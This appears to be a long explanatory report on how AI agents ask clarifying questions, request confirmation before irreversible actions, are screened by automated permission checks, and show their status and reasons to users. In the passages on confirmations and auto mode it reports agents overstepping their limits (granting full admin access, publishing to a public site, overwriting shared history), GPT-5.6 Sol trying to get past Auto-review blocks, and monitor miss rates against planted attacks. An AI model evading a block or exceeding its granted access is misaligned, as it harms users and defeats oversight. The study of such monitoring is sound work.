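Pu and colleagues removed one or two details from 100 tasks that Claude Opus 4.5 could solve with full instructions. With those details missing, it solved 47% without help and 78% when it could ask a simulated user. On phones, being able to ask can matter more than skill. In *AmbiBench* (2026), AutoGLM, which cannot ask, completed 65% of tasks with detailed instructions and none with ambiguous ones. Fairy, a less skilled agent that can ask, completed 26% of tasks with incomplete instructions.

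Asking more questions does not necessarily help more. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each solved 32 percentage points more of Pu and colleagues' 100 tasks when they could ask questions, but GPT-5.2 asked about twice as many. A language model that reviewed the conversations flagged needless questions in 38% of the runs where GPT-5.2 asked any. In the April HiL-Bench tests, between 46% and 74% of the agents' questions counted in the table addressed none of the gaps.

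Each question interrupts the user and delays the work, and too many erode trust. Sometimes the user doesn't know the answer. *Asking What Matters* (2026), a study of questions about programming tasks, adds that irrelevant answers clutter the model's input and can cancel the benefit of useful ones.

Agents can adjust how often they ask questions if they know how busy the user is. Pu and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 either that the user was waiting for its questions, or that the user was a busy executive and it should make reasonable assumptions about minor details and interrupt only to prevent a factual failure. It asked 266 questions in the first case and 124 in the second. With fewer than half as many questions, it kept about two thirds of the gain in its average progress score (16.7 points, down from 25.6).

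### Intent that a model represents but does not act on

Sometimes a question is pointless because the user has already made their intent clear. *They Infer What You Meant* (Kwon, 2026) examines messages in which people share something they have made, such as a birdhouse, and want either recognition or criticism. The messages ended identically, and only the earlier words showed which one the sender wanted.

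Kwon trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of six open models just before they replied. In all six, it perfectly distinguished senders who wanted feedback from those who wanted recognition, even with phrasings it had not seen. When senders only implied their intent, for instance by mentioning that the object was a birthday present, the classifier was still right 87% to 95% of the time. Yet three of the models respected the wish for recognition in only 57% to 65% of cases, often giving unrequested feedback. The other three respected it in 82% to 93% of cases.

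To test whether the unused information could change the replies, Kwon strengthened an internal signal closely tied to the intent. This raised the rate to between 85% and 98% in the three weaker models. This suggests that a model can work out what the user wants and still give a reply that ignores it. Asking the user a clarifying question would not fix that, but an explicit instruction worked about as well as strengthening the signal.

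The experiment covers short chat replies by fairly small models and a choice between two intents. It is unclear whether the same gap affects the tool calls of a large agent. If it does, an agent could accurately report that it has little uncertainty about the request and still do the wrong thing.

### The best time to ask

The value of an answer also depends on how much work the agent has already done. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) give the example of an agent that spends 30 actions on a quarterly report before learning that the user meant fiscal quarters, not calendar quarters. They reason that an answer can save only the work that doesn't already depend on the missing fact.

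They tested this by inserting the missing information at fixed points in a run, whether or not the agent had asked for it. The table gives the share of short tool-use tasks that agents solved in at least one of three attempts.

| Missing information | Never supplied | After 10% of the run | After 30% | After 50% | After 70% | After 90% | Supplied from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
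| The goal | 40% | 78% | 50% | 44% | 39% | 39% | 80% |
| An input, such as which file to use | 33% | 46% | 36% | 36% | 32% | 25% | 57% |

An answer about the goal helps almost as much as a complete request if it comes early, but it loses about three quarters of that benefit if it comes 30% of the way through the run. Answers about inputs lose their value more slowly. One that arrives near the end is worse than none, perhaps because the agent disrupts finished work to fit it in. The groups of tasks were small, and this pattern is not universal. On a harder programming benchmark, agents that learned of a missing restriction after 90% of the run solved 68% of tasks, compared with 56% if they never learned of it.

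When agents were left to decide for themselves when to ask questions, they asked too late or not at all. On average, GPT-5.2 asked its first question 43% of the way through a run and Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked its first halfway through, while Gemini 3 Flash never asked.

Asking everything at the start would not work either, because many gaps become visible only during the work. In Trinh and colleagues' database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the gaps when it could explore the database, but 11% when it had only the task description. An agent can largely avoid this dilemma by exploring first, as it would before drafting a plan, and asking before it changes anything.

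### Proceeding on a visible, reversible assumption

If a mistake is easy to undo, the agent can make its best guess, tell the user and carry on. In *Agents' Last Doubt*, Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2026) treat such a reversible action as one of four options at each step, alongside asking the user, searching for information and taking an irreversible action. They copied a simulated environment at 1,036 decision points and tried every available option from each. They scored the results for success, interaction burden and irreversible actions taken without the required authorization.

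Asking first did not make these unauthorized actions rarer. They occurred in 4.3% of runs that began with a question and 3.4% of runs that began with a reversible action, although the two sets of situations differed slightly. A small model trained on the results learned to choose among the options and modestly improved the agents' overall scores, by up to 0.06. The agents were also small models, so stronger ones may benefit less.

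After archiving old files on a shared drive, the agent could write: "I've assumed that 'old' means untouched for three years. The 214 files are in Archive, and I can move them back." The user only has to reply if they disagree, and one message is enough. The note should appear next to the result so that the user sees it.

The assumption also has to stay easy to reverse. Moving 214 files back might take 3 minutes today, but much longer next week, after colleagues have changed their links to point to the archive. Assumptions about the goal are riskier than assumptions about a single input, because more of the later work depends on them. The agent can start with a guess and ask just before it takes a step that would make the guess hard to undo. With the shared notes, that means asking before it grants access, because it can withdraw the permission afterwards but cannot make the recipient forget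 what they have read.

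## Asking for confirmation before irreversible actions

Before sharing those notes, an agent can ask the user to approve that one step in a confirmation prompt, which can show the actual recipient and level of access. Such a prompt matters most before an irreversible action, meaning one that is impossible or very hard to undo, such as making a payment, sending a message or deleting data without a backup.

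A confirmation prompt prevents a mistake only if the agent shows it and the user notices what is wrong. Current agents ask fairly reliably, but users seem to notice problems much less often. At least one large developer now leaves most decisions about whether to approve an action to an automated check.

### From a risky action to a decision

Suppose the archive on the shared drive has run out of space and the agent wants to delete 60 duplicate files to make room. A confirmation goes through five steps:

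1. The model writes the tool call that would delete the files.
2. The model itself, a list of rules or a separate checking program classifies the call as risky.
3. The program that runs the agent holds the call and shows the user a prompt.
4. The user reads the prompt and compares the action with what they want.
5. The user approves or refuses. The program then either runs the call or tells the model about the refusal.

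An agent can misclassify an action, and so not ask for confirmation, if it is wrong about what the action will do. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.6 deleted users' files in a handful of cases when it had full access to their computers and no sandbox, an isolated environment that limits damage. The model tried to change a setting for a temporary folder but wiped the user's entire home folder instead. OpenAI called this an honest mistake.

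An agent also has to accept a refusal. OpenAI tested this with Auto-review, a feature of its coding agent Codex in which a second model approves or blocks certain commands. After Auto-review blocked an action, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the decision in 5% of runs, mostly by repeating a similar command, while GPT-6 Astra never tried to.

### Why reversibility depends on context

Deleting a file is easy to reverse if the drive keeps a copy the user can restore, and permanent if no copy exists. A backup from last night restores everything except today's edits, and a backup on the same drive as the file doesn't help if the agent deletes both. If the service empties its trash folder after 30 days, a deletion that nobody notices by then becomes permanent.

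A classifier that looks only for the word "delete" will ask about many harmless actions and miss some harmful ones. The automated check in Claude Code uses some of the context. For example, one common command returns a programming project to its last saved version and discards every later change. According to Anthropic, the check first looks for unsaved changes that the command would destroy. Before the agent uploads code, the check also looks at whether the destination is public or private. The upload command can be the same in both cases, but code can't be taken back once strangers have copied it from a public site.

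The size of the damage matters as well as reversibility, since few people mind permanently losing a scratch file. Anthropic combined the two in a scale from 0 to 10 for grading harm in real sessions. Overwriting a scratch file scored 0, deleting rows from a company's live database scored 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scored 10.

Some actions that look routine are hard to undo. Claude Code's automated mode lets the agent edit files inside the current project without a check, because the user can review those edits with version control, which stores earlier versions. But version control has no copy of changes the user has not yet saved to it, so an ordinary file edit can destroy hours of work. A list of dangerous action types would probably not include such an edit. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a test that places a user's changes where the agent might overwrite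 them and measures whether it does. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.83 for avoiding this, slightly below GPT-5.5's 0.88.

### The confirmation signal in Gemini

Google builds the classification into its interface for computer-use agents that run on Gemini models. The model proposes a click or keystroke with a short statement of its intent. An internal safety system may add a field called "safety_decision", which classifies the action as allowed, blocked or in need of confirmation. If the action needs confirmation, the field includes an explanation, which the developer's program should show to the user and then wait for an answer. If the user agrees, the program performs the action and sends back a "safety_acknowledgement" with the result.

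The policies cover payments, sensitive records, messages, new accounts, changes to stored data, privacy consent and legal terms. Developers can ask to switch some of them off, though the model may still request confirmation in some cases. Google's example switches off the policy on stored data for an agent told to clean up a folder "by archiving old logs", a task similar to the one on the shared drive.

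The signal leaves the developer to word the prompt and to make the program wait for an answer. In Google's documentation, the sample explanation is "Must check check-box", next to the coordinates of a click. A user could not tell from this which box the agent would tick or what ticking it would commit them to. The sample code prints the explanation and continues without waiting for an answer. This behavior is a placeholder, but a developer could easily leave it in.

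Google's suggested instructions are more useful. They have the agent fill in the whole form or write the whole message, then ask just before the final click on "Send" or "Confirm Purchase", so the user can see the real recipient and amount on the screen. But they also require confirmation before the agent logs in to an account, downloads a file or accepts a cookie banner. An agent that visits twenty websites could ask dozens of times about things that hardly matter, and by the time it asks about a payment, the user may be approving requests without reading them.

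### How reliably agents ask

Confirmation recall is how often an agent asks for confirmation before actions that require it. In July 2025, OpenAI reported an overall recall of 91.0% for ChatGPT agent. It considers this an underestimate, because the test wrongly counted many correct runs as failures. Two versions of Operator, OpenAI's earlier browser agent, scored 90.8% and 92.1%. Among critical actions, ChatGPT agent's recall was 100% for payments and for changes to who can access a document, and 99.9% for high-stakes messages.

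A year later, the scores for GPT-5.6 were much the same:

| System | Payments | High-stakes messages | Confirmations in general |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT agent | 100% | 99.9% | 91% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 100% | 94% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 98% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98% | 99% | 93% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 98% | 98% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 100% | 99% | 93% |

OpenAI revises its tests between releases, so differences of a few points may not mean much. If the tests reflected ordinary use, an agent that scored 98% and made one purchase a week would make about one a year without asking. Recall also isn't affected by needless prompts, so an agent that asked before every click would score 100% but be too tedious to use.

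The developer can influence when the agent asks. GPT-5.6 follows a confirmation policy, a set of written instructions about when to pause, and developers can supply their own. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI measured how much difference such a policy makes. The models worked in realistic office software on deliberately tricky tasks, with ambiguous instructions and similar-looking resources. The figures are the rates of unintended outcomes:

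| Outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any unintended outcome | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorized transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Unauthorized message | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Data leak | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

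The policy more than halved the overall rate for GPT-5.6 Sol, mainly by preventing transactions. It did little for GPT-6 Astra, which was already careful. The newer GPT-6.2 models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, according to Mowshowitz's (2026) summary of their system card, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. These tests presumably don't count a transaction as unauthorized if someone approved it, so they can't show what happens when a user approves the wrong one.

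### How reliably users answer

Anthropic tested how users answer permission prompts with 1,053 paid professional testers, who used Claude Code in a specially prepared environment. They knew it was an evaluation but not which behavior the researchers were measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The automated check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%).

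Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more other prompts. The automated check did equally well throughout. The decline fits what developers call approval fatigue, in which people who have to approve one harmless action after another stop paying close attention. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures come from different people. Testers who got through 50 prompts may have been quicker to approve from the start.

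Anthropic was testing its own product in this experiment, and the result supports a change that lets its agent run longer without interruption. The testers were also not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer whose files are at risk and may have read the prompts less carefully. But knowing about the evaluation may have made them more careful than usual. The planted commands were clearly dangerous, whereas a real agent's mistake often looks like a reasonable next step and should be harder to spot. The true rate for ordinary users could therefore be higher or lower than 13.6%, but it would have to be several times higher to come close to 89%.

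In everyday use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Anthropic's earlier article *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the figure at 93%. A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. If one command in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of commands. The planted commands are much better evidence because the right answer was known in advance.

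Many users have avoided the prompts. Anthropic reports that 62% have either switched off permission checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, the text commands that control a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions begin with the checks off. Among active users of the command-line version, 5% have rules that allow any shell command, and another 43% have rules that let the agent run any program in a language such as Python, which in practice allows it to do almost anything. Without an automated check, these people would often have no check at all.

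### Multiplying the two stages

An agent and its user stop a dangerous action only if the agent asks and the user refuses, so one can multiply the two rates. The following calculation is purely illustrative, because the rates come from different products, tasks and kinds of mistake:

| Assumption | Agent asks | User refuses | Dangerous actions stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average rates from both tests | 91% | 13.6% | 12% |
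| Early in a session | 91% | 17% | 15% |
| After 50 prompts | 91% | 5% | 5% |
| Agent always asks | 100% | 13.6% | 14% |
| User catches half of the dangerous actions | 91% | 50% | 46% |

At the average rates, about 88% of the dangerous actions would go ahead. Training the agent to ask every time would raise the share stopped only from 12.4% to 13.6%, about one more in every hundred. Developers have much more to gain from helping users catch dangerous actions when asked, or from relying less on users to catch them.

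### Replacing routine prompts with automated checks

Anthropic now relies less on asking users for confirmation. In August 2026, it made "auto mode" the default in Claude Code for individual and team subscribers, and in October it announced the same change for most of its Claude apps. In this mode, a separate model decides whether each potentially risky action may run.

The checking model sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations, because the agent might write a persuasive excuse such as "the user implicitly approved this earlier". As Anthropic explains, a fast filter first gives a yes-or-no answer and errs on the side of blocking. If the filter flags an action, the model reasons about it more carefully and makes the final decision. When the model blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks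 in a row or twenty in a session, the user has to step in.

This check isn't subject to fatigue, and its false alarms do little harm. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's employees, it blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. After a false alarm, the agent usually needs just one more attempt, while a needless prompt interrupts a person and makes them a little less likely to read the next one.

The check has also stopped serious mistakes inside Anthropic. In one case, a user asked the agent to set up read-only access to billing data, and the agent chose a role with full administrative control. In another, the agent could not upload a report to an internal drive, so it tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. Neither action would alarm someone who saw it described only as "setting up access" or "uploading the report".

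Anthropic also had a model grade real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose the mode themselves, and they may have preferred to approve actions by hand when the work was risky. The percentages also apply only to flagged sessions, so they don't show how often either mode leads to harm overall.

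### What the automated check misses

In the experiment, the check allowed 11% of commands that were meant to be clearly dangerous. It does somewhat worse on agents' real mistakes. Anthropic tested an earlier version on 52 actions from real sessions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, and it missed 17% of them. The sample is small, but it is closer to ordinary use than commands that researchers planted.

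In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. One user asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed change to shared code), and the agent decided to overwrite the code's shared history, which the request did not mention. In other cases, the check treated the user's approval of one action as permission for a similar one. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewriting the check's instructions but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

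The fast filter alone would have missed only 6.6% of the 52 actions, but it blocked 8.5% of harmless actions. Adding the second, slower judgment reduces false alarms to 0.4% but raises misses to 17%. A company that cares more about protecting its database than about avoiding interruptions might reasonably prefer the fast filter alone.

The check also misses some deliberate attacks. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. After Anthropic gave the check more information about the environment, its miss rate across these attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Among attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the updated check caught about half of those the earlier version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught.

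Anthropic concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backward for someone who carefully reads every prompt. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. That advice is sound, but the experiment suggests that people who think they review carefully may be wrong.

### Rarer and more informative prompts

A designer can also keep confirmation prompts but show fewer of them, with more useful information in each. People then have less reason to approve by reflex, and may judge each prompt as critically as they judge Claude Code's plans, 39% of which they reject.

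The experiment gives limited support for this approach. Testers did better early in a session than after 50 prompts, but even early on they approved about five in six dangerous commands, so showing fewer prompts per session would probably not be enough. A weekly prompt might get more attention than the third prompt of the morning, but the experiment did not test prompts that rare.

It also did not compare different wordings. A prompt for deleting the duplicates could show only the command and a folder name, or it could read, "Permanently delete 60 files? There is no backup, and someone opened three of them this week." The second version gives the user a reason to hesitate and something specific to check. As with announcements, the program should supply these details, not the model. It is unknown whether such a prompt would raise the catch rate to 20% or 80%, and much of the case for keeping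 prompts depends on the answer.

Automated checks can reduce the number of confirmation prompts. Suppose one command in a thousand is dangerous. A user who reviews every command sees 999 harmless ones for each dangerous one. A check that missed 17% of dangerous commands and flagged 0.4% of harmless ones, the error rates that Anthropic measured, would flag about five commands in a thousand. Roughly one in six of those would be dangerous, so the user would have much more reason to read each prompt carefully.

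But simply passing the flagged commands to the user would not work. The testers approved 800 of the 937 commands that the automated check blocked, so if they had made the final decision from the same prompts, 85% of the blocked commands would have run. The prompt would at least have to show that a check had flagged the action, and why. Making refusal the default would also help, because a user who clicks without reading would then refuse the action.

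Asking people to approve the commands that the check allows would add almost no protection. Testers caught six of the 116 dangerous commands that the check missed. Adding the testers would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%, but they would have had to answer every prompt.

### Decisions only the user can make

A check can't always determine what the user meant, no matter how accurately it recognizes danger. Anthropic describes a user who asked an agent to "cancel my job" on a shared computer cluster. The agent searched the running jobs, picked the one with the most similar name and tried to delete it. The job might have belonged to someone else. Another user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", which are separate lines of work on the same code. The agent tried to delete them from the shared server, though the user may have meant only the copies on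 their own computer.

Anthropic designed its check to block both actions, because the requests were vague and the agent had filled in the details itself. This prevents the damage but leaves the user's job running. The check also can't identify the right job. It doesn't receive the results of the agent's searches, so it can't tell whether the agent found the job's number in a list or made it up. Anthropic accepts this limitation because hostile instructions often enter through search results and web pages, and a check that doesn't read them is harder to manipulate.

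The user could identify the right job in seconds if the prompt showed each job's name, owner and starting time. Asking the user to choose from a list would work better here than asking them to approve the agent's guess, because someone in a hurry can approve a wrong guess without reading it but has to look at a list to find their own job.

Before deleting duplicates from a shared drive, a program can confirm that the files are identical and check for a backup. But these checks won't reveal that the company has promised its auditors a separate copy of one of them. If the confirmation prompt lists "59 files in Reports and 1 in Audit 2025", the user has a fair chance of remembering that promise before the file is deleted.

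## Showing the agent's state, reasons and expected outcomes

Confirmation prompts appear only before particular steps, but a status display can show users at any time what the agent is doing, why, and what outcome to expect. Much of the research on what such a display should contain comes from the military, where one person may supervise several robots or uncrewed aircraft.

### Situation awareness and the SAT model

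Situation awareness is a person's knowledge of what is happening around them that matters for their task. Endsley's 1995 theory divides it into three levels: perceiving, understanding and projecting. *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017) illustrates these levels with a military pilot. The pilot perceives three enemy aircraft and their speed and position, understands what it means that they are close together in that area, and projects how likely they are to attack.

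When a machine acts on its own, the person supervising it needs the same kind of knowledge about the machine. Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, a report for the US Army, turned Endsley's levels into a guide to what an agent should show its operator. Their Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency model, or SAT, also has three levels:

- **Level 1:** the agent's goal, its current status and the actions it proposes;
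- **Level 2:** its reasons for those actions, including the constraints and trade-offs it considered;
- **Level 3:** the outcomes it expects, how uncertain they are, and its own limitations, such as how often it has been wrong.

In Endsley's theory, each level builds on the one before, but SAT's levels follow this order less strictly. Chen and colleagues suggest that an operator with little time may need only the proposed action and its expected outcome, without the reasons. Bhaskara noted in 2017 that nobody had tested this.

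The model is meant to help people trust an agent as much as it deserves. Chen and colleagues stress that more information should lower trust if it reveals that the agent is unreliable. A good display therefore has to make people less likely both to accept the agent's advice when it is wrong (overreliance) and to reject it when it is right.

Every extra piece of information also takes effort to read. A display can reduce that effort by showing reasons visually instead of in words. Chen and colleagues describe a design in which a vehicle's icon is larger the sooner the vehicle can reach the target, and fainter if it lacks the right equipment. The operator can see at a glance why the agent did not choose the nearest vehicle. An agent that books flights could gray out nonrefundable fares to show why it did not choose the cheapest one.

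### A display for a refundable flight

Suppose a user asks a computer-use agent to book a refundable round trip to Lisbon for a week in mid-May, for less than $400. When the agent reaches the payment page, the display could have one line for each level:

| Level | Line on the display | What software can verify | What rests on the model's account |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Status | "Booking Lisbon, May 12–19, for Maria Lopez. On the airline's payment page. $368, not yet paid." | The web address, the dates, name and amount on the page, and that the agent has not clicked "Pay" | That this is the trip the user wants |
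| 2. Reason | "I chose the Flex fare because you asked for a refundable ticket. The $291 fare is not refundable." | That both fares appeared in the search results, and that the user wrote "refundable" | That this is why the model chose the fare |
| 3. Outcome | "You can cancel until May 11. I could not find out whether the airline refunds your card or gives you a voucher." | The sentence in the fare rules that gives the deadline | That the rule applies to this ticket, and that the model searched properly for the form of the refund |

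The program that runs the agent can read the web address from the browser and the payment amount from the page's code without asking the model. In a desktop application, the program may have only a picture of the screen, and text-recognition software can misread a digit. Even an accurate reading can mislead, because a fraudulent site can display any amount and company name. The user therefore needs to see the web address, which identifies who will receive the money.

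Each line can expose a different mistake. If the user meant the following week, the dates in the status line will show the mistake. If the agent had chosen a noon flight because it wrongly believed that the user hates early mornings, the status line would look normal and only the reason line would show the false belief, provided the stated reason was the real one. The voucher problem appears only in the outcome line, because it concerns what happens after the booking.

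The program could copy the relevant sentence from the fare rules and show it beside the model's summary. The user could then catch a misreading, such as a summary that calls a fare refundable when the rules allow free changes but no refund.

The best way to express uncertainty in the outcome line is less clear. Chen and colleagues found the research inconsistent, but they recommend ranges or graphics over single probabilities, which people tend to misread near 0% and 100%. For example, a rise from 95% to 99% looks small, but it increases the odds of success from 19:1 to 99:1. For military use, they also recommend giving the chance of success instead of the chance of failure, because people tend to take bigger risks when they think in terms of losses. A traveler still needs to know that $368 is at stake, so a booking display should probably give both. For the refund, the line states which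 fact is missing instead of giving a percentage, so the traveler can look up the airline's policy.

### Letting the user answer back

The original model covers only what the agent shows the person. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues, 2018) extends it to two-way communication. The person also shares goals, reasons and expectations, while the agent shows what it believes the person is doing and which of them is responsible for each part of the task. At every level of the display, the person should be able to correct the agent or tell it something it doesn't know.

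An agent might plan around three constraints even though the operator knows from an intelligence report that one of them no longer matters. If the agent shows its reasons, the operator can tell it to ignore that constraint. Otherwise the operator may never learn that the plan was worse than it had to be.

The traveler could also change the dates in the status line, raise the price limit that the reason line is based on, or note next to the outcome line that a voucher is not acceptable. In the extended model, a change at one level affects the others. If the traveler rules out vouchers, the agent may have to choose another airline, with a new price and new fare rules. If the Flex fare sells out before the agent pays, the expected outcome no longer holds and the agent has to choose again. The program should then replace all three lines together, because otherwise the display could show the reason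 for one fare beside the price of another.

Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues considered adding a chat box to one of their simulations, and thought it would require either extensive training for the user or an agent that understood ordinary language well. Language models now meet the second condition, but the agent still needs to show how it understood the message. If the traveler types "cash only", the agent might misread this and look for an airline that accepts cash. A revised line such as "The refund must go back to your card" would show the traveler that the agent had understood.

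The 2018 paper based this proposed extension on three research programs in which information flowed mainly from agent to human. It left tests of two-way communication to later work.

### Experiments with uncrewed vehicles

Mercado and colleagues (2016) ran the best-known experiment behind SAT, and Bhaskara describes it in detail. College students supervised a group of uncrewed vehicles. For each mission, an agent proposed two plans and recommended Plan A. The students had to weigh the vehicles' speed, coverage and capabilities against a commander's instructions and incoming messages, only some of which were relevant. They either followed the recommendation or chose Plan B.

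The agent used three displays. The simplest showed only the plans. The second added the agent's reasons, as text and as a wheel whose wedges showed how much each factor counted. The third also showed uncertainty, using transparent wedges and statements such as "It is uncertain how fog will affect speed."

The first two columns of figures below come from Bhaskara's account, with the values for the simplest display calculated from the increases it reports. The last two columns are calculations of how many decisions would be right if the students kept these rates with an agent that was right 60% or 90% of the time.

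| Display | Accepted right advice | Rejected wrong advice | Right decisions, agent right 60% of the time | Right decisions, agent right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plans only | 76% | 55% | 68% | 74% |
| Plans and reasons | 87% | 67% | 79% | 85% |
| Plans, reasons and uncertainty | 89% | 81% | 86% | 88% |
| No display: accept everything | 100% | 0% | 60% | 90% |

Showing reasons helped the students both when the advice was right and when it was wrong. Also showing uncertainty made no significant difference when the advice was right, but it reduced overreliance from 33% to 19%. Neither response times nor perceived workload differed between the displays.

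The calculation shows that even a good display adds little if the agent is rarely wrong. If the agent is right 90% of the time, someone who accepts all its advice would make slightly more right decisions than the students with the fullest display, because the students would sometimes reject good advice. In practice, people would probably reject less advice from an agent that had proved reliable. The two errors also differ in cost, since rejecting a good flight may mean paying a slightly higher fare, while accepting a wrong, nonrefundable one could cost the traveler $368.

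The experiment's conditions favored transparency because the information supporting the agent's recommendations was always accurate, even when the recommendations were wrong. A language model's stated reasons are not always accurate, so these results apply more directly to the parts of a display that software can verify.

Stowers and colleagues repeated the experiment with a slightly different interface and separated predictions from uncertainty. According to Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues, people again performed best with the fullest display and their workload did not rise, but they responded more slowly this time. Bhaskara adds that people rated the fullest display least usable, and that the original report of the study gave too few statistics to judge whether the differences were significant.

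Adding more information to a reason can also undo its benefit. In experiments by Wright and colleagues, people guided a convoy while an agent called RoboLeader recommended changes of route. People who saw a reason with the recommendation, such as dense fog ahead, accepted fewer wrong recommendations than people who saw only the recommendation. A third group saw the reason and the age of the report behind it, such as one hour, and did about as badly as people who saw no reason. Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues suggest that the age was hard to interpret. Fog might have lifted after an hour, and the display didn't help people judge whether it had.

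The people who saw only the reason made the best use of RoboLeader but reported trusting it least. Higher trust ratings are therefore weak evidence that a display works.

In a second experiment, participants had information about the route RoboLeader proposed as well as their original one. The agent's reasons then gave little benefit and seemed to hurt people who had described themselves as prone to complacency. Reasons may be most valuable when they tell users something they could not already see.

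Few of these studies measured situation awareness itself. In one that did, *Using Agent Transparency To Support Situation Awareness Of The Autonomous Squad Member*, 60 people looked for threats in a virtual environment while keeping track of a robot that carried supplies. The experimenters paused the simulation from time to time to ask about the robot. People answered questions about its current status equally well with all four displays. Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues report that adding only the robot's reasons to its status brought no measurable improvement, but people understood those reasons better when the display also included predictions. Adding uncertainty did not improve the answers any further. Perhaps it is easier to understand why a robot takes a detour when one can see how much fuel it expects to save.

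### Mixed results across studies

Bhaskara's review covers five such studies and concludes that showing people the agent's reasons tends to improve their performance, but adding further information does not reliably help. In one study, people who directed soldiers along a route used less fuel when they saw the reasoning behind the options, but their fuel use rose again when the display also predicted how each choice would affect resources.

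Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022) reached a more favorable conclusion in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, a review of 17 controlled experiments. They found that transparency had a promising effect on situation awareness and performance, without adding mental workload, when people responded to an agent's proposals or supervised it. They did not extend this conclusion to people who only monitored an agent. Van de Merwe's dissertation, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, similarly reports that transparency in autonomous collision avoidance affected situation awareness and performance but not workload.

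In *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency*, Rajabiyazdi combined the results of ten studies and could not conclude that transparency improves task performance on average. This is another reason for caution, but it does not show that transparency has no effect. The average covers fog warnings, resource forecasts and statements of uncertainty, so it may not reflect the effect of any one of them, especially if some help and others distract.

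*Deciphering Automation Transparency* (2025) reports more recent experiments in which additional information improved performance only when the system also recommended a decision. This fits van de Merwe and colleagues' more favorable result for people who respond to proposals. For software agents, it suggests that the reason line will help more beside a fare the agent proposes to buy than in a running log that requires no response from the user.

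The user's ability to concentrate also seems to matter. *The benefits of automation transparency are dependent on human …* (2025) reports that greater transparency improved accuracy for people with good control of their attention but did not help people with poorer control. Many people do something else while using a software agent, so they may respond more like the second group. The study did not test this, because it compared different people rather than the same people when busy and when free.

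Product designers often let users choose how much detail to see, as Claude Code does with file names. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues found that people used automation more accurately when it was more transparent, but that letting them choose the level of transparency made them no more accurate than a fixed setting did. Users may still prefer to have the choice. But designers who know that a certain fact prevents mistakes should show it by default, not just offer an option to reveal it.

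The evidence is strongest for showing a short, accurate reason next to a specific proposal. Showing predictions and uncertainty has helped in some experiments and hurt in others, so a designer would have to test them on the actual task.

### Untrained users, absent users and several agents

SAT grew out of work with military operators, who know their task and can learn what each symbol on a display means. Chen and colleagues recommend special training in interpreting predictions and their uncertainty. Mercado and colleagues' participants were students, so the benefits do not depend on professional experience, but they were given two plans and known criteria for judging between them.

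A traveler may not know that some "flexible" fares allow changes but no refund, and would then not notice if the display left this out. The outcome line therefore has to state consequences that an expert could work out alone, such as "If you cancel, you will get a voucher, not your money." Travelers know what they want, so they can judge the status line more easily than a vehicle operator, who has to work out what a commander wants.

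The designers of the squad robot could draw an icon for each of its motives, such as saving time or saving fuel. A computer-use agent may book a flight today and fill in a tax form tomorrow, so nobody can draw icons for all its motives in advance. A designer can still choose the three questions that the display answers, but the model has to write most of the answers. The program can check only the kinds of detail that recur across tasks, such as addresses, amounts, recipients and changed files.

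Situation awareness also concerns the present and the near future, but a user who returns after an hour needs to know what happened in the meantime. Chen and colleagues cite Lee's proposal that a system should show the history of its purpose, process and performance. For the flight, the agent could add a fourth line: "Since 2:10, I have compared 14 flights and ruled out 9 as nonrefundable. The price has risen from $352 to $368."

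By then, the other lines may be out of date. It would be better for the program to check the price again when the user returns and show the new one than to add "price checked one hour ago", because the RoboLeader results suggest that people don't know what to do with the age of a report. If the expected outcome changes while the user is away, for instance because only tickets with voucher refunds are left, the agent has to send a message, because the user won't see an update on the screen.

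A person who supervises ten agents would have thirty lines to read, so the suggestion to omit reasons when time is short seems sensible here. The display could give each agent one line with its next action and expected outcome, list the agents closest to an irreversible action first, and show an agent's reasons once it proposes such an action.

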